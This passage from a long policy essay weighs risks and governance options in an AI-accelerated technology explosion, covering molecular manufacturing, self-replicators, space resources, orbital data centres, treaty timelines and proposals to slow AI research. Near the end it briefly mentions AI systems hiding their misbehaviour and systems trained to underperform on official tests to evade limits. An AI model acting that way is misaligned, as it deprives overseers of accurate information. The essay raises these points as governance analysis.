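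Drexler admits a long chain of developments remains, but he expects design to be the slow part, so AI would set the pace. His own history gives some reason to doubt this. The first step took about forty years, and design was the obstacle until recently, but later steps may depend more on trying reactions in a vacuum chamber and finding out why they fail. AI could avoid many experiments by simulating thousands of candidate tools and choosing the best few, but each generation of tools still has to work before anyone can use it to build the next.

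### Cheap weapons and cheap protection

A mature factory would make weapons the same way it makes anything else. If an insect-sized drone weighs 10 grams, a million desktop factories, each making a kilogram an hour, could produce one for every person on Earth in about three and a half days. At the rate today's factories make smartphones, that would take nearly seven years.

Arms races would shorten in much the same proportion. A government that found its rival ahead might have weeks to respond instead of years. It also could not easily tell from outside what the rival's factories were making, since the same machines would produce both medicines and missiles. Factories might also multiply quickly. If each could make its own weight in an hour, twenty doublings would turn one into about a million in less than a day, given enough power and raw material.

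Atomically precise manufacturing rearranges atoms but cannot turn one element into another, so a country that wanted more nuclear warheads would still need uranium or plutonium. A million factories would also need about a thousand tonnes of purified chemicals an hour. Supplies on that scale are hard to hide, so inspectors might find it easier to monitor the chemicals than the factories.

Fear of such weapons could start a race before they existed. In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler warned that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. He was arguing that the United States and its allies should do the research, but any other government could reason the same way.

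The protective uses are just as large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists targeted medicines, machines that repair cells and devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Faster production may matter more than any of these. Defences often lag because people have to manufacture and distribute them, and a desktop factory would speed up both.

In the earlier example, tenfold faster research meant that the weapon arrived 4.5 years before the defence, because the defence still took 5 years to manufacture and distribute. If local factories cut those 5 years to a month or two, the defence would be ready after about 1.6 years, before the weapon. This works for air filters, sensors and respirators. It helps much less with a vaccine, which still has to go through trials in people, and it doesn't help a country that has no such factories when its enemy does.

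A factory's computers could be programmed not to make known weapons, much as some photocopiers are programmed not to copy banknotes. That might restrain ordinary owners, but a government that wanted weapons would build factories without the restriction.

### Machines that copy themselves

The best-known fear is still "gray goo", the self-replicating machines that spread out of control in Drexler's 1986 book. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that biology proves rapidly self-replicating machines are possible in principle, and that artificial ones might have no natural predators.

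In a 2004 paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler explained why useful factories do not need such machines. Factories could multiply quickly without any part being able to live on its own. They would stay where their owners put them and depend on purified chemicals, external power and instructions from a computer, so they could not spread in the wild. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* cites the paper for the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic replicators.

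Phoenix and Drexler thought that free-living replicators would be difficult to build and of little use, and that governments should prohibit them. They were more worried about ordinary weapons, which are easier to make and attract more money. Their argument is reassuring about accidents, but less so about someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible, since that person would care little about ease or profit.

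Robert Freitas examined that case in a 2000 paper on the limits to such a disaster. Replicators have to break down and rebuild the material they consume, which releases heat. Freitas assumed that this takes about 100 million joules per kilogram. The world's plants, animals and microbes have a dry mass of roughly a trillion tonnes, so converting all of it would release about 10^23 joules. If that happened in a day, the heat would be released about ten times as fast as the Earth absorbs energy from the Sun.

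Freitas estimated that a plague slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish, and that a faster one would run hotter and so be easier to notice. He recommended monitoring the Earth's surface with infrared satellites and preparing countermeasures.

This is more reassuring about the end of the world than about smaller disasters. Replicators that attacked one crop in one region would release little heat and could still cause a famine. Detecting the replicators also helps only if somebody can stop them. The nearest real danger of this kind may be biological, since the proposed mirror bacteria would reproduce without a factory.

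### Early or late

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in a technology explosion, when much more capable AI systems should be available to help prepare for it. They therefore see limited value in preparing now, but they still want some people to develop expertise, since the technology could affect other problems.

The current state of laboratory work supports their ordering. Suppose the first factory would take another 60 years at the ordinary pace, including 12 years of slow experiments. If everything else went ten times faster but those experiments didn't speed up at all, the factory would arrive after almost 17 years, well after the compressed decade had ended. If the experiments also went three times as fast, it would arrive after about 9. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the date depends on the slowest laboratory work. Engineered pathogens, cyberattacks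 and drone swarms don't need a comparable chain of new tools.

Atomically precise manufacturing might also come sooner, because engineers could use AI to design later generations of machines before anyone can build the first, and because the key experiments involve small instruments, not giant reactors or accelerators. If a single machine could make its own parts, and the number of machines then doubled every day, governments would have less than two months (54 doublings) between that first machine and industrial production, although early machines would probably copy themselves far more slowly.

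Even a technology that arrives late in a compressed decade might be only seven or eight years away, and negotiating a treaty can take longer than that, so some preparation may need to start now. It would cost little to employ a few specialists to track how many mechanical reactions work reliably and whether any protein machine can follow instructions from a computer. A ban on free-living replicators would also be easier to agree on before anyone has one to give up. Beyond that, money spent now on air filters or software repairs would probably do more good, because the threats they address are much closer.

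The timing of atomically precise manufacturing also matters for other technologies. Drexler expects better materials and production methods to cut the mass and cost of spacecraft at least tenfold. If the factories worked as he describes, they would remove much of the manufacturing delay that now separates missile shields, drone swarms and industry in space. These technologies could then arrive together, even if atomically precise manufacturing itself came late.

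## Space resources: whether a technological lead could become permanent

The worry about space is that a country or company briefly ahead in AI and robotics could make its lead permanent by taking energy and materials that nobody yet owns. It could do this without attacking anyone, whereas most of the other technologies in this debate threaten people directly.

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the share as two-billionths, which is more than four times too high.) Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, about 1/9,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output would provide about 20 billion times as much energy as people use now.

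MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a race for space resources to Russia's expansion. Russia grew from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire about 50 times as large by 1900, partly because it had better military technology. It still holds most of that land, despite two revolutions and the break-up of the Soviet Union since then.

The comparison is good evidence that a country can keep territory after losing the advantage that won it, but poor evidence that territory brings dominance, since Russia has about 11 percent of the world's land and about 2 percent of its economic output. The expansion also involved much conquest and averaged only 1.1 percent a year, so rivals had centuries to respond. Siberia had furs to sell and people to tax from the start, whereas an asteroid yields nothing until someone pays for the machines to mine it.

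### From rockets to a solar swarm

Turning a lead into control of the solar system would take cheap launch, then mining, then machines that build more machines, and finally solar collectors on an enormous scale.

Launch is the most advanced of these. Putting a kilogram into orbit costs roughly $1,500, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026). Much lower prices depend on SpaceX reusing its Starship rocket as routinely as it reuses the smaller Falcon. Chinese companies have also started to land reusable rockets, according to headlines collected in *fp week in review 46*, so any American lead in launch may not last.

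Space mining has barely begun. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. The OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back about 122 grams of rock from the asteroid Bennu at a cost of around $10 million a gram, though it was a scientific mission. Private companies have had little success so far. AstroForge, which has raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, lost contact with its first deep-space craft soon after launch in February 2025. A week later, a commercial lander carrying a NASA drill to look for ice near the Moon's south pole ended up on its side.

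In March 2026 NASA presented an updated strategy for building a lasting presence on the Moon in phases, and China aims to land astronauts there by 2030. But early mining could become less attractive as rockets improve and launches get cheaper, because water from the Moon has to compete with water delivered from Earth.

No one has built an industry that can copy itself. A 1980 NASA study described a 100-tonne factory that would land on the Moon and build a copy of itself in a year. Suppose such a factory could make 96 percent of its own mass, and the remaining 4 tonnes, mostly computer chips and precision parts, came from Earth. Ten doublings would produce about a thousand factories and need some 4,000 tonnes of imports. Twenty doublings would produce about a million factories and need 4.2 million tonnes, or roughly 42,000 flights by a rocket that could land 100 tonnes on the Moon. The industry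 could grow without Earth only if it also made the last few percent. Those parts are the hardest to make, and no country currently produces advanced chips entirely on its own.

The last stage is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how people might build one by taking apart Mercury, using the energy from the first collectors to mine material for the next. In their plan, the mining takes 31 years, and 99 percent of the material comes in the last four. The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that building a full swarm from asteroids instead would take between 20 and 60 years, but its author concedes that this range is a subjective opinion.

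One sceptic who commented on the essay likened the people now working on the necessary technology to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a gigafactory. The groups studying space mining and power transmission are small, separate and short of money. AI could help design the machines, but somebody would still have to test them in dust, vacuum and radiation, and repairs would be slow.

### Data centres in orbit

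Computing may be the first large industry in space, because its product weighs nothing and can be sent to Earth by radio or laser. A solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and a company that builds there does not have to wait years for a grid connection.

In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its AI chips on satellites. Early in 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

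Parrack and Moorhouse are more cautious. They estimate that solar power in space would match the cost of off-grid power on the ground if the launch price fell to about $250 a kilogram, and would be cheaper than every current power source on Earth at about $50. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite needed 10 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. A one-gigawatt data centre would then weigh 10,000 tonnes, and launching it would cost $15 billion at today's price, $2.5 billion at $250 a kilogram and $500 million at $50.

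They do not expect orbital data centres to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. If Starship stays on schedule, they think these centres could compete on cost with today's ground-based ones within three to five years. Failed chips would be hard to replace in orbit, so operators might need about 38 percent more supporting hardware over five years. Slow links between satellites would probably limit the centres at first to running trained models, since training requires much more communication between chips. These estimates assume that AI does not transform the economy first, so a technology explosion could bring the dates forward.

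Others are far more pessimistic. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data-centre energy, said that computing in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* Her estimate is striking because Google has an orbital project of its own. Musk's company, which sells launches, has a financial interest in the idea. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues that companies are relying on rough calculations that ignore how hard it is to use all that sunlight and processing power in practice. He concludes that the necessary technology is a long way off, according to *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026).

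Cooling is one of the disputed points. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator at 60°C that emits from both sides sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre, while a good solar panel produces about 340. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need nearly 3 square kilometres of panels and about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, ignoring the heat the radiators would absorb from the Sun and Earth. This supports Parrack and Moorhouse's view that cooling is manageable, at least in terms of radiator area. The satellites would still need plumbing that can carry heat from millions of chips to the radiators and keep working for years.

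People on the ground may also oppose orbital data centers. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* warned that the satellites would be visible from everyone's backyard.

### When a head start becomes permanent

Suppose two countries build industries in space that double in size equally fast, but one country starts earlier. The leader's industry will be larger by a factor of

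2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

A leader that starts one year ahead of a rival stays twice as large if both double in size every year. If both expanded until nothing was left to claim, the leader would end up with two-thirds of the total, a great advantage but not complete control. If both doubled every month instead, the leader would be 4,096 times as large and would take more than 99.9 percent. So whether a short lead becomes permanent depends largely on how quickly machines in space can copy themselves, which nobody knows.

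A late starter could also catch up by spending more. In one example from *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a country or company invests $500 million in a solar swarm and a rival notices four years later. The rival would have to invest about $40 billion to catch up, because the first swarm would have grown 80-fold. The United States spends more than 20 times that on its armed forces every year, so the sum would not stop a government that understood the stakes, although the essay presents it as daunting. Building that many collectors might still take too long.

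The rival would first have to notice the swarm. The essay suggests that someone could disguise it as asteroid mining or build it on the far side of the Sun, but gives this only about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long. It also says owners could shade one another's collectors by building closer to the Sun, until the heat became too great to go any closer. That might favour whoever had the best design over whoever started first.

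Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, has examined whether one country could become dominant through growth alone. Its article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that space could let a country lock in dominance it already had. Space could create that dominance only if the race for its resources were close to winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60 percent of the world economy could seize more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. The article also predicts that other countries would copy new technology quickly unless the leader made a large, coordinated effort to stop them, because much of the world's manufacturing would probably happen outside the leading country, where people could take the new machines apart.

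Scarce locations are one way a race could become winner-takes-all. The most useful places on the Moon include craters that may hold ice and a few polar ridges with almost constant sunlight. Each kind probably has fewer than ten important sites, most only a few kilometres across. The best orbits for solar-powered satellites are also limited.

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that if the first mover took the best orbits and lunar sites, a rival's trillion-dollar programme would cost $49–73 billion more, or roughly 5 to 7 percent. A rival that thought its future depended on space would pay that, so on these figures, losing those locations would slow it but not exclude it.

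A leader could do more by using force. Stone and colleagues also consider interceptors in orbit that would destroy rival rockets during launch. They estimate that such a system would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this, since Golden Dome would cost about as much. But they sized the system against today's fixed launch sites, and a rival might launch from ships or new sites. Shooting down a nuclear power's rockets would also be an act of war, so the leader would no longer be winning peacefully.

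The peaceful version of the argument looks less secure than it did. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary said that the country had weapons in orbit to defend its forces (Salter, 2026, *The tragedy of the orbital commons*). In 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Thin solar collectors and other fragile structures would be easy targets, so a quiet monopoly would be harder to keep if others had such weapons.

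### Who may own what

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds every major space power. It leaves all countries free to explore and use space, but Article II forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty does not mention mining, and lawyers disagree about whether someone who digs up lunar ice can own it.

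Supporters of space mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, which nobody owns, although crews own what they catch. Opponents answer that permanently removing a deposit is a way of appropriating it, and that fish, unlike mineral deposits, reproduce.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, rules out ownership of resources still in the ground, and commits its members to set up international rules for mining once it is about to become feasible. But fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

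The United States took the opposite course in 2015 with a law that lets its citizens own and sell material they extract from space, but disclaims American sovereignty over the place it came from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. *International legal and national aspects of regulation of space resource extraction activities*, by Pavlova and Klyuchnikova, compares these laws with the treaty's ban on appropriation and describes Russia's criticism of them.

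The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, support the American reading. About 60 countries have now signed, but China and Russia have not. Under these non-binding principles, extracting resources does not in itself count as national appropriation, and countries may announce safety zones around their operations to prevent interference.

The second unsettled question is whether anyone can use a safety zone to hold a site. The Outer Space Treaty lets countries build stations and keep control of their equipment, and it requires others to show due regard for their activities. A country could put a solar farm on one of the few well-lit ridges and ask everyone to stay two kilometres away because rocket exhaust would damage the panels. Nobody else could then use the ridge, even though the country had not claimed any territory. If the equipment stayed for 50 years,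 a country that arrived later would be shut out almost as if the first country owned the site.

A United Nations working group has been trying to agree on principles for both questions. In July 2025, its chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, put clauses on extraction and temporary safety zones in a separate part of their *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, for provisions on which members had no common understanding. The extraction clause was still in dispute that October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

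In the latest draft, from September 2026, the chair has chosen between, merged or removed many of the earlier alternatives, according to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026). Member states can still change the draft, and they planned up to six meetings between 24 September and the April 2027 legal session of COPUOS, the UN committee on outer space. Under the five-year plan in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the final text is due in 2027, and the General Assembly might then adopt it.

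Even then the principles would not be binding, and a binding treaty is unlikely to follow soon. In an April 2026 United Nations transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the American delegation calls the current law effective and sees no need for further binding agreements.

The draft principles may also miss solar energy, the resource that matters most here. Optional wording in the July 2025 version would have excluded solar energy and satellite orbits from the definition of space resources. The rules would then cover mining a few tonnes of lunar ice but not collecting a thousandth of the Sun's output. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that it is currently legal to gain power over others by building a Dyson swarm. No treaty forbids collecting sunlight, and spacecraft already do it routinely, but a swarm that left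 others no usable room near the Sun would surely provoke a dispute over free access.

### Other stars

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated in 2013 that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could launch probes towards every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's energy output. The probes would carry machinery to build new industry on arrival, which would then make more probes.

As a simpler minimum, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The figure is about 14 seconds, assuming perfect efficiency and no fuel for slowing down. Such probes could reach the nearest ten star systems in around a decade.

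They also think that defenders would have the advantage in other star systems. An attacker would have to bring everything across light years, while the settlers could use a whole star's energy to defend themselves. If so, whoever arrived first might keep a system indefinitely. But a probe fast enough to reach other stars could also be a dangerous weapon. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a one-kilogram probe carries as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the largest nuclear test. Settlers spread across many small habitats might survive such attacks, but a planet would be hard to protect. The claim is no more than plausible, because calculations of this kind are the only evidence for it.

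One proposal would ban settlement missions to other stars unless a large majority of countries consented. Countries would give up little by agreeing to this now, because nobody can launch such a mission. The ban would need an exception for science, since five spacecraft are already leaving the solar system. It would be easiest to enforce before launch, while the mission's huge power supply was still being built, and almost impossible to enforce afterwards.

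### Too late for the crowded decade?

The main objection is that space resources would come too late to matter while other dangerous technologies were arriving, and for the first ten years this looks right. In the earlier projection of an industrial explosion, industry is about 24 times its present size after a decade. If energy use grew in proportion, it would still equal only about 0.3 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country could therefore become far richer than its rivals without leaving the planet, and a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suspects that growth on Earth would decide the contest first.

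Heat could push industry into space sooner than a shortage of sunlight would. At 100 times today's energy use, waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide, unless much of the energy came from sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. If industry doubled every 20 months, it would reach that point about three and a half years after the end of the decade. Space would then start to matter soon after the most crowded period, and whoever was ahead at the end of that period would be best placed to expand.

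That is a reason to agree on rules early. In 1967, two years before anyone walked on the Moon, countries accepted a ban on claiming it, when neither superpower could be sure of winning the race there. The ban has lasted almost 60 years. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues for deciding in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes, because delaying risky activities in space would often take more international agreement than is feasible. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if the law clearly forbade an exclusive grab for resources, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

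A treaty cannot restrain a country that has become strong enough to ignore it. Any member can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, and if research moved at ten times its present pace, that year would bring a decade's worth of new technology. Early rules are more useful for helping other countries recognise a violation and act together while they can still stop the leading country.

Bad rules can also last. If mining companies spend the next ten years working under the 2015 American law and the laws modeled on it, first come, first served could become the accepted custom before anything valuable is at stake. The countries now negotiating could still limit the size and duration of safety zones and extend the principles to large-scale solar collection. Both changes would be easier to agree on while nobody has a ridge or a swarm of solar collectors to defend.

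## Whether institutions can speed up or the order of inventions can be changed

Countries agreed on the Outer Space Treaty nine years after the first satellite. If research ran ten times as fast as it does today, a treaty that took nine years would come after about 90 years' worth of new technology. Some responses to new technologies have taken much longer, and others only months.

| Problem | Response | Time taken | Ordinary progress in that time at a tenfold pace |
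|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, July 1968 | 23 years | 230 years |
| Chemists warn that CFCs could destroy ozone, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | 130 years |
| Sputnik reaches orbit, October 1957 | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | 9 years | 90 years |
| Scientists report a hole in the ozone layer, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | 23 years |
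| Scientists publish the COVID-19 genome, January 2020 | Britain authorises a vaccine, December 2020 | 11 months | 9 years |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Washington and Moscow agree on a hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | 7 years |

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 doesn't fit in the table because its most important part, an inspection system, was never adopted. The convention bans countries from developing or possessing biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a huge secret programme. Negotiators worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose American commercial and military secrets.

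Institutions may have been able to move faster than these dates show. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy only ten months after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union refused. Much of the 23-year delay came from disagreement, so a faster way of writing treaties would have saved little time. Rapid invention might frighten rivals into agreeing sooner, or it might convince each of them that it could win.

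### What made the quick responses quick

Few companies made the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts. The largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986, when it thought it could develop substitutes. Governments already had a framework, because they had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months before scientists reported the ozone hole. The protocol lets its members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty.

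The ozone agreement could also survive some cheating. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), writes that imperfect enforcement may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas one breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. In 2018 scientists noticed that someone was again releasing a banned chemical, CFC-11, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell, with little lasting harm, but the release of an engineered plague might do damage that could not be corrected afterward.

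Wartime governments can give orders and spend almost without limit. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, but British and French purchases had begun to pay for larger factories before the United States entered the war. In 2020, governments paid companies to manufacture vaccines before the trials had finished, but the vaccine designs still depended on years of earlier research.

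In each of these cases, people could see the danger and build on others' earlier work. During a decade of very rapid invention, people would be greatly alarmed but would have little time to do that preparatory work.

### Governments' own use of AI

Officials might work faster if they used AI themselves. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of generative AI uses reported by a group of agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

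The benefits are less clear. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate trial at the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials, who often named adoption as the deciding factor in AI's military effects. One of them, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, compared AI to a feast set before someone who cannot open their mouth.

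AI speeds up only part of an institution's work, even when the institution adopts it enthusiastically. Suppose a new regulation takes 24 months: 8 for analysis and drafting, 4 for public comment and 12 for negotiation. Instant analysis and drafting would cut the total to 16 months, making the process 1.5 times as fast. Governments can shorten the other stages, as they do in emergencies, but the public then has less chance to catch mistakes.

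AI might eventually help with negotiation too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI delegates that could examine both sides' secrets, reach an agreement and then delete everything except the terms. Such delegates could help with biological inspections, which failed partly because of fears that they would expose secrets. But rival governments would have to trust the same software.

International proposals on AI are still at an early stage. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN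 chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but at that stage they know too little about its harms. By the time they understand the harms, they have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, CFCs came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. When chemists discovered the danger in 1974, much of the world's refrigeration depended on CFCs.

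Acceleration would make the dilemma worse. Suppose a technology's harms become clear after 5 years and it becomes too entrenched to change after 8, which gives governments 3 years to act. If both happened ten times as fast, governments would have less than four months. If only the entrenchment happened ten times as fast, the harms would become clear more than four years too late.

Acting early is also risky because the rules may aim at the wrong thing. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that people can later reverse. For AI, that might mean rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, or that take effect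 only under certain conditions.

Governments have sometimes banned a weapon in time. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg cites the 1977 convention against using weather modification in war and the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. The Red Cross called the laser ban the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. Both weapons were fairly easy to give up, since military weather modification barely worked and few armed forces wanted to blind people.

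Sandberg examined a longer list of cases and found no ban that was completely effective. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to do so. In the 1990s, for example, the American government failed to stop the spread of strong encryption because anyone could copy the code.

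By these standards, enriched uranium and orbital missile shields are good targets for control, though governments want both, while cyberattacks are a poor target. Engineered pathogens fall in between, because the equipment is small but most of the researchers work openly and need funding. Sandberg finds that bans restrain research more than they restrain the use of existing technology, which is a reason to act while a dangerous organism is still a research proposal.

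### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed differential technological development because he thought it was probably impossible to stop a commercially valuable technology for good. He expected governments and funders to have more influence over when each technology arrived than over whether it did. In biology, he wanted them to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear while slowing the development and spread of weapons.

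The order of inventions is partly an accident. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. But some inventions depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could have built a computer before switches existed.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues argue in *Differential technology development* (2022) that governments can influence the order of inventions, and they cite low-emission energy as evidence. They divide protective inventions into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. In the case of coal power, a sea wall is a defensive technology because it protects people from some of the damage, carbon capture is a safety technology because it makes the power station less harmful, and solar panels are a substitute for the power station. They republished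 the idea in 2024 under the name *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

Solar power shows both the promise and the difficulty of changing the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised solar panels long before they could compete with coal, and the price of solar electricity fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s. But this took decades of support, and the coal plants had already been built.

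In a fast-moving world, paying for protective research may do less than paying for production. In the earlier invented example with tenfold faster research, the weapon took 2 years, and the defence took 1.5 years of research and 5 of manufacture and distribution. Defenders and regulators could try to close the window in several ways:

| Change | Remaining window |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years |
| Research on the defence goes twice as fast again | 3.75 years |
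| Research on the weapon goes half as fast | 2.5 years |
| Manufacture and distribution take 2 years instead of 5 | 1.5 years |

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of this approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It favours technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He worries that whoever takes charge of safety could become a danger, and points out that governments funded risky virus research. His preferred defences include clean indoor air, secure software and public fact-checking systems, which protect people regardless of who is in power.

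Critics replied that this would work if powerful AI were fifty years away but not if it were three. In *d/acc*, Buterin calls this the most compelling argument against his first essay. He accepts that if the risk is high and time is short, speeding up protection may not be enough, and slowing the dangerous work may also be necessary. He would start by making people who use, deploy or develop AI liable for the harm it causes. He also suggests holding owners liable when an AI hacks their equipment, which would give every laboratory and power company a reason to improve its security.

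A deeper difficulty is knowing which research is protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, lists technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield can encourage a first strike. A vaccine can protect the attacker's own population during a biological attack. Bostrom treated some forms of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as a danger, while other people consider geoengineering a possible protection against global warming.

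Bostrom's own list now looks doubtful. In 2002 he recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many people would now call such work protective, though he thinks it might turn out to be essential. Flame-retardant building materials are one of Nielsen's clear examples of a protective technology, but in 2013 governments agreed to phase out a flame retardant common in polystyrene insulation because it was toxic and built up in living things.

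The labels are still useful in some cases. One rough test is whether a country would mind if its rivals had the same technology. Few governments would object to a rival's air filters or software repairs, but many would object to its missile shield. Nielsen recommends that independent people regularly reassess such judgements, which would be harder if the technologies changed every few months.

Faster AI research could also change the order of inventions by itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that work on AI safety might speed up less than work on capabilities because its success is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. But AI forecasting could improve quickly and help governments predict attacks.

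### Changing the pace

Governments could limit how fast AI research accelerates instead of sorting inventions one by one. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company might have to meet conditions, such as adequately monitoring its automated researchers' work, before expanding their use. Governments could also limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, or prepare to pause particular research projects inside data centres.

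Such a limit could give people nearly two more years to find problems and build defences. In the earlier calculation of a software explosion, each doubling of software quality took 76 percent as long as the one before, and nine doublings took about a year and a half. If a rule capped progress at today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, those nine doublings would take about three years and four months.

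Enforcing the limit would be difficult, because better algorithms are hard to detect from outside and a company might train its systems to do badly on the official tests. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside AI companies, much as the American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. This could work in a country that required it by law, but rival governments probably wouldn't welcome each other's inspectors.

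Buterin favours a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would run only if three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would apply to every machine, so nobody could stop a rival's computers while keeping their own running.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth equation can be used to estimate how much a soft pause would slow technology. Progress at ten times today's pace needs about 21.5 times today's research effort, of which people would supply 1 part and AI systems 20.5. If research lost the same share of computing as everything else, a 90 percent cut in computing would reduce the pace to about 2.3 times today's, and a 99 percent cut would reduce it to about 1.15 times.

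The hardware is the main obstacle. According to Pruet and colleagues, the United States alone already has more than five million AI chips built without such a lock. Control over new chips is more plausible, because one Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced ones. Nielsen heard from people in the industry that copying ASML's technology would be surprisingly hard, and thinks it could take well over a decade. AI could also shorten the time needed to copy it.

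MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for starting the acceleration earlier. A feedback loop in software can continue only while there are large improvements left to find. If people find some of them now, fewer will remain when AI systems take over the research, so progress at its fastest will be slower. If ten doublings remain and each takes 76 percent as long as the last, progress ends up about 16 times as fast as at the start. If human researchers had already made three of the ten, it would end up only about 7 times as fast.

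The calculation assumes a fixed number of possible improvements, and nobody knows how many remain. Starting earlier also brings the dangers forward, before defences are ready, and gives companies an excuse to race. An older analysis, *differential technological development some early thinking*, found that faster AI progress could easily reduce the total risk of an extreme catastrophe, but that other guesses about some very uncertain quantities led to the opposite conclusion. This is a weak basis for deliberately speeding up. Much of the opportunity to start earlier has also passed, because AI research has already begun to accelerate.

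### What slowing down would cost

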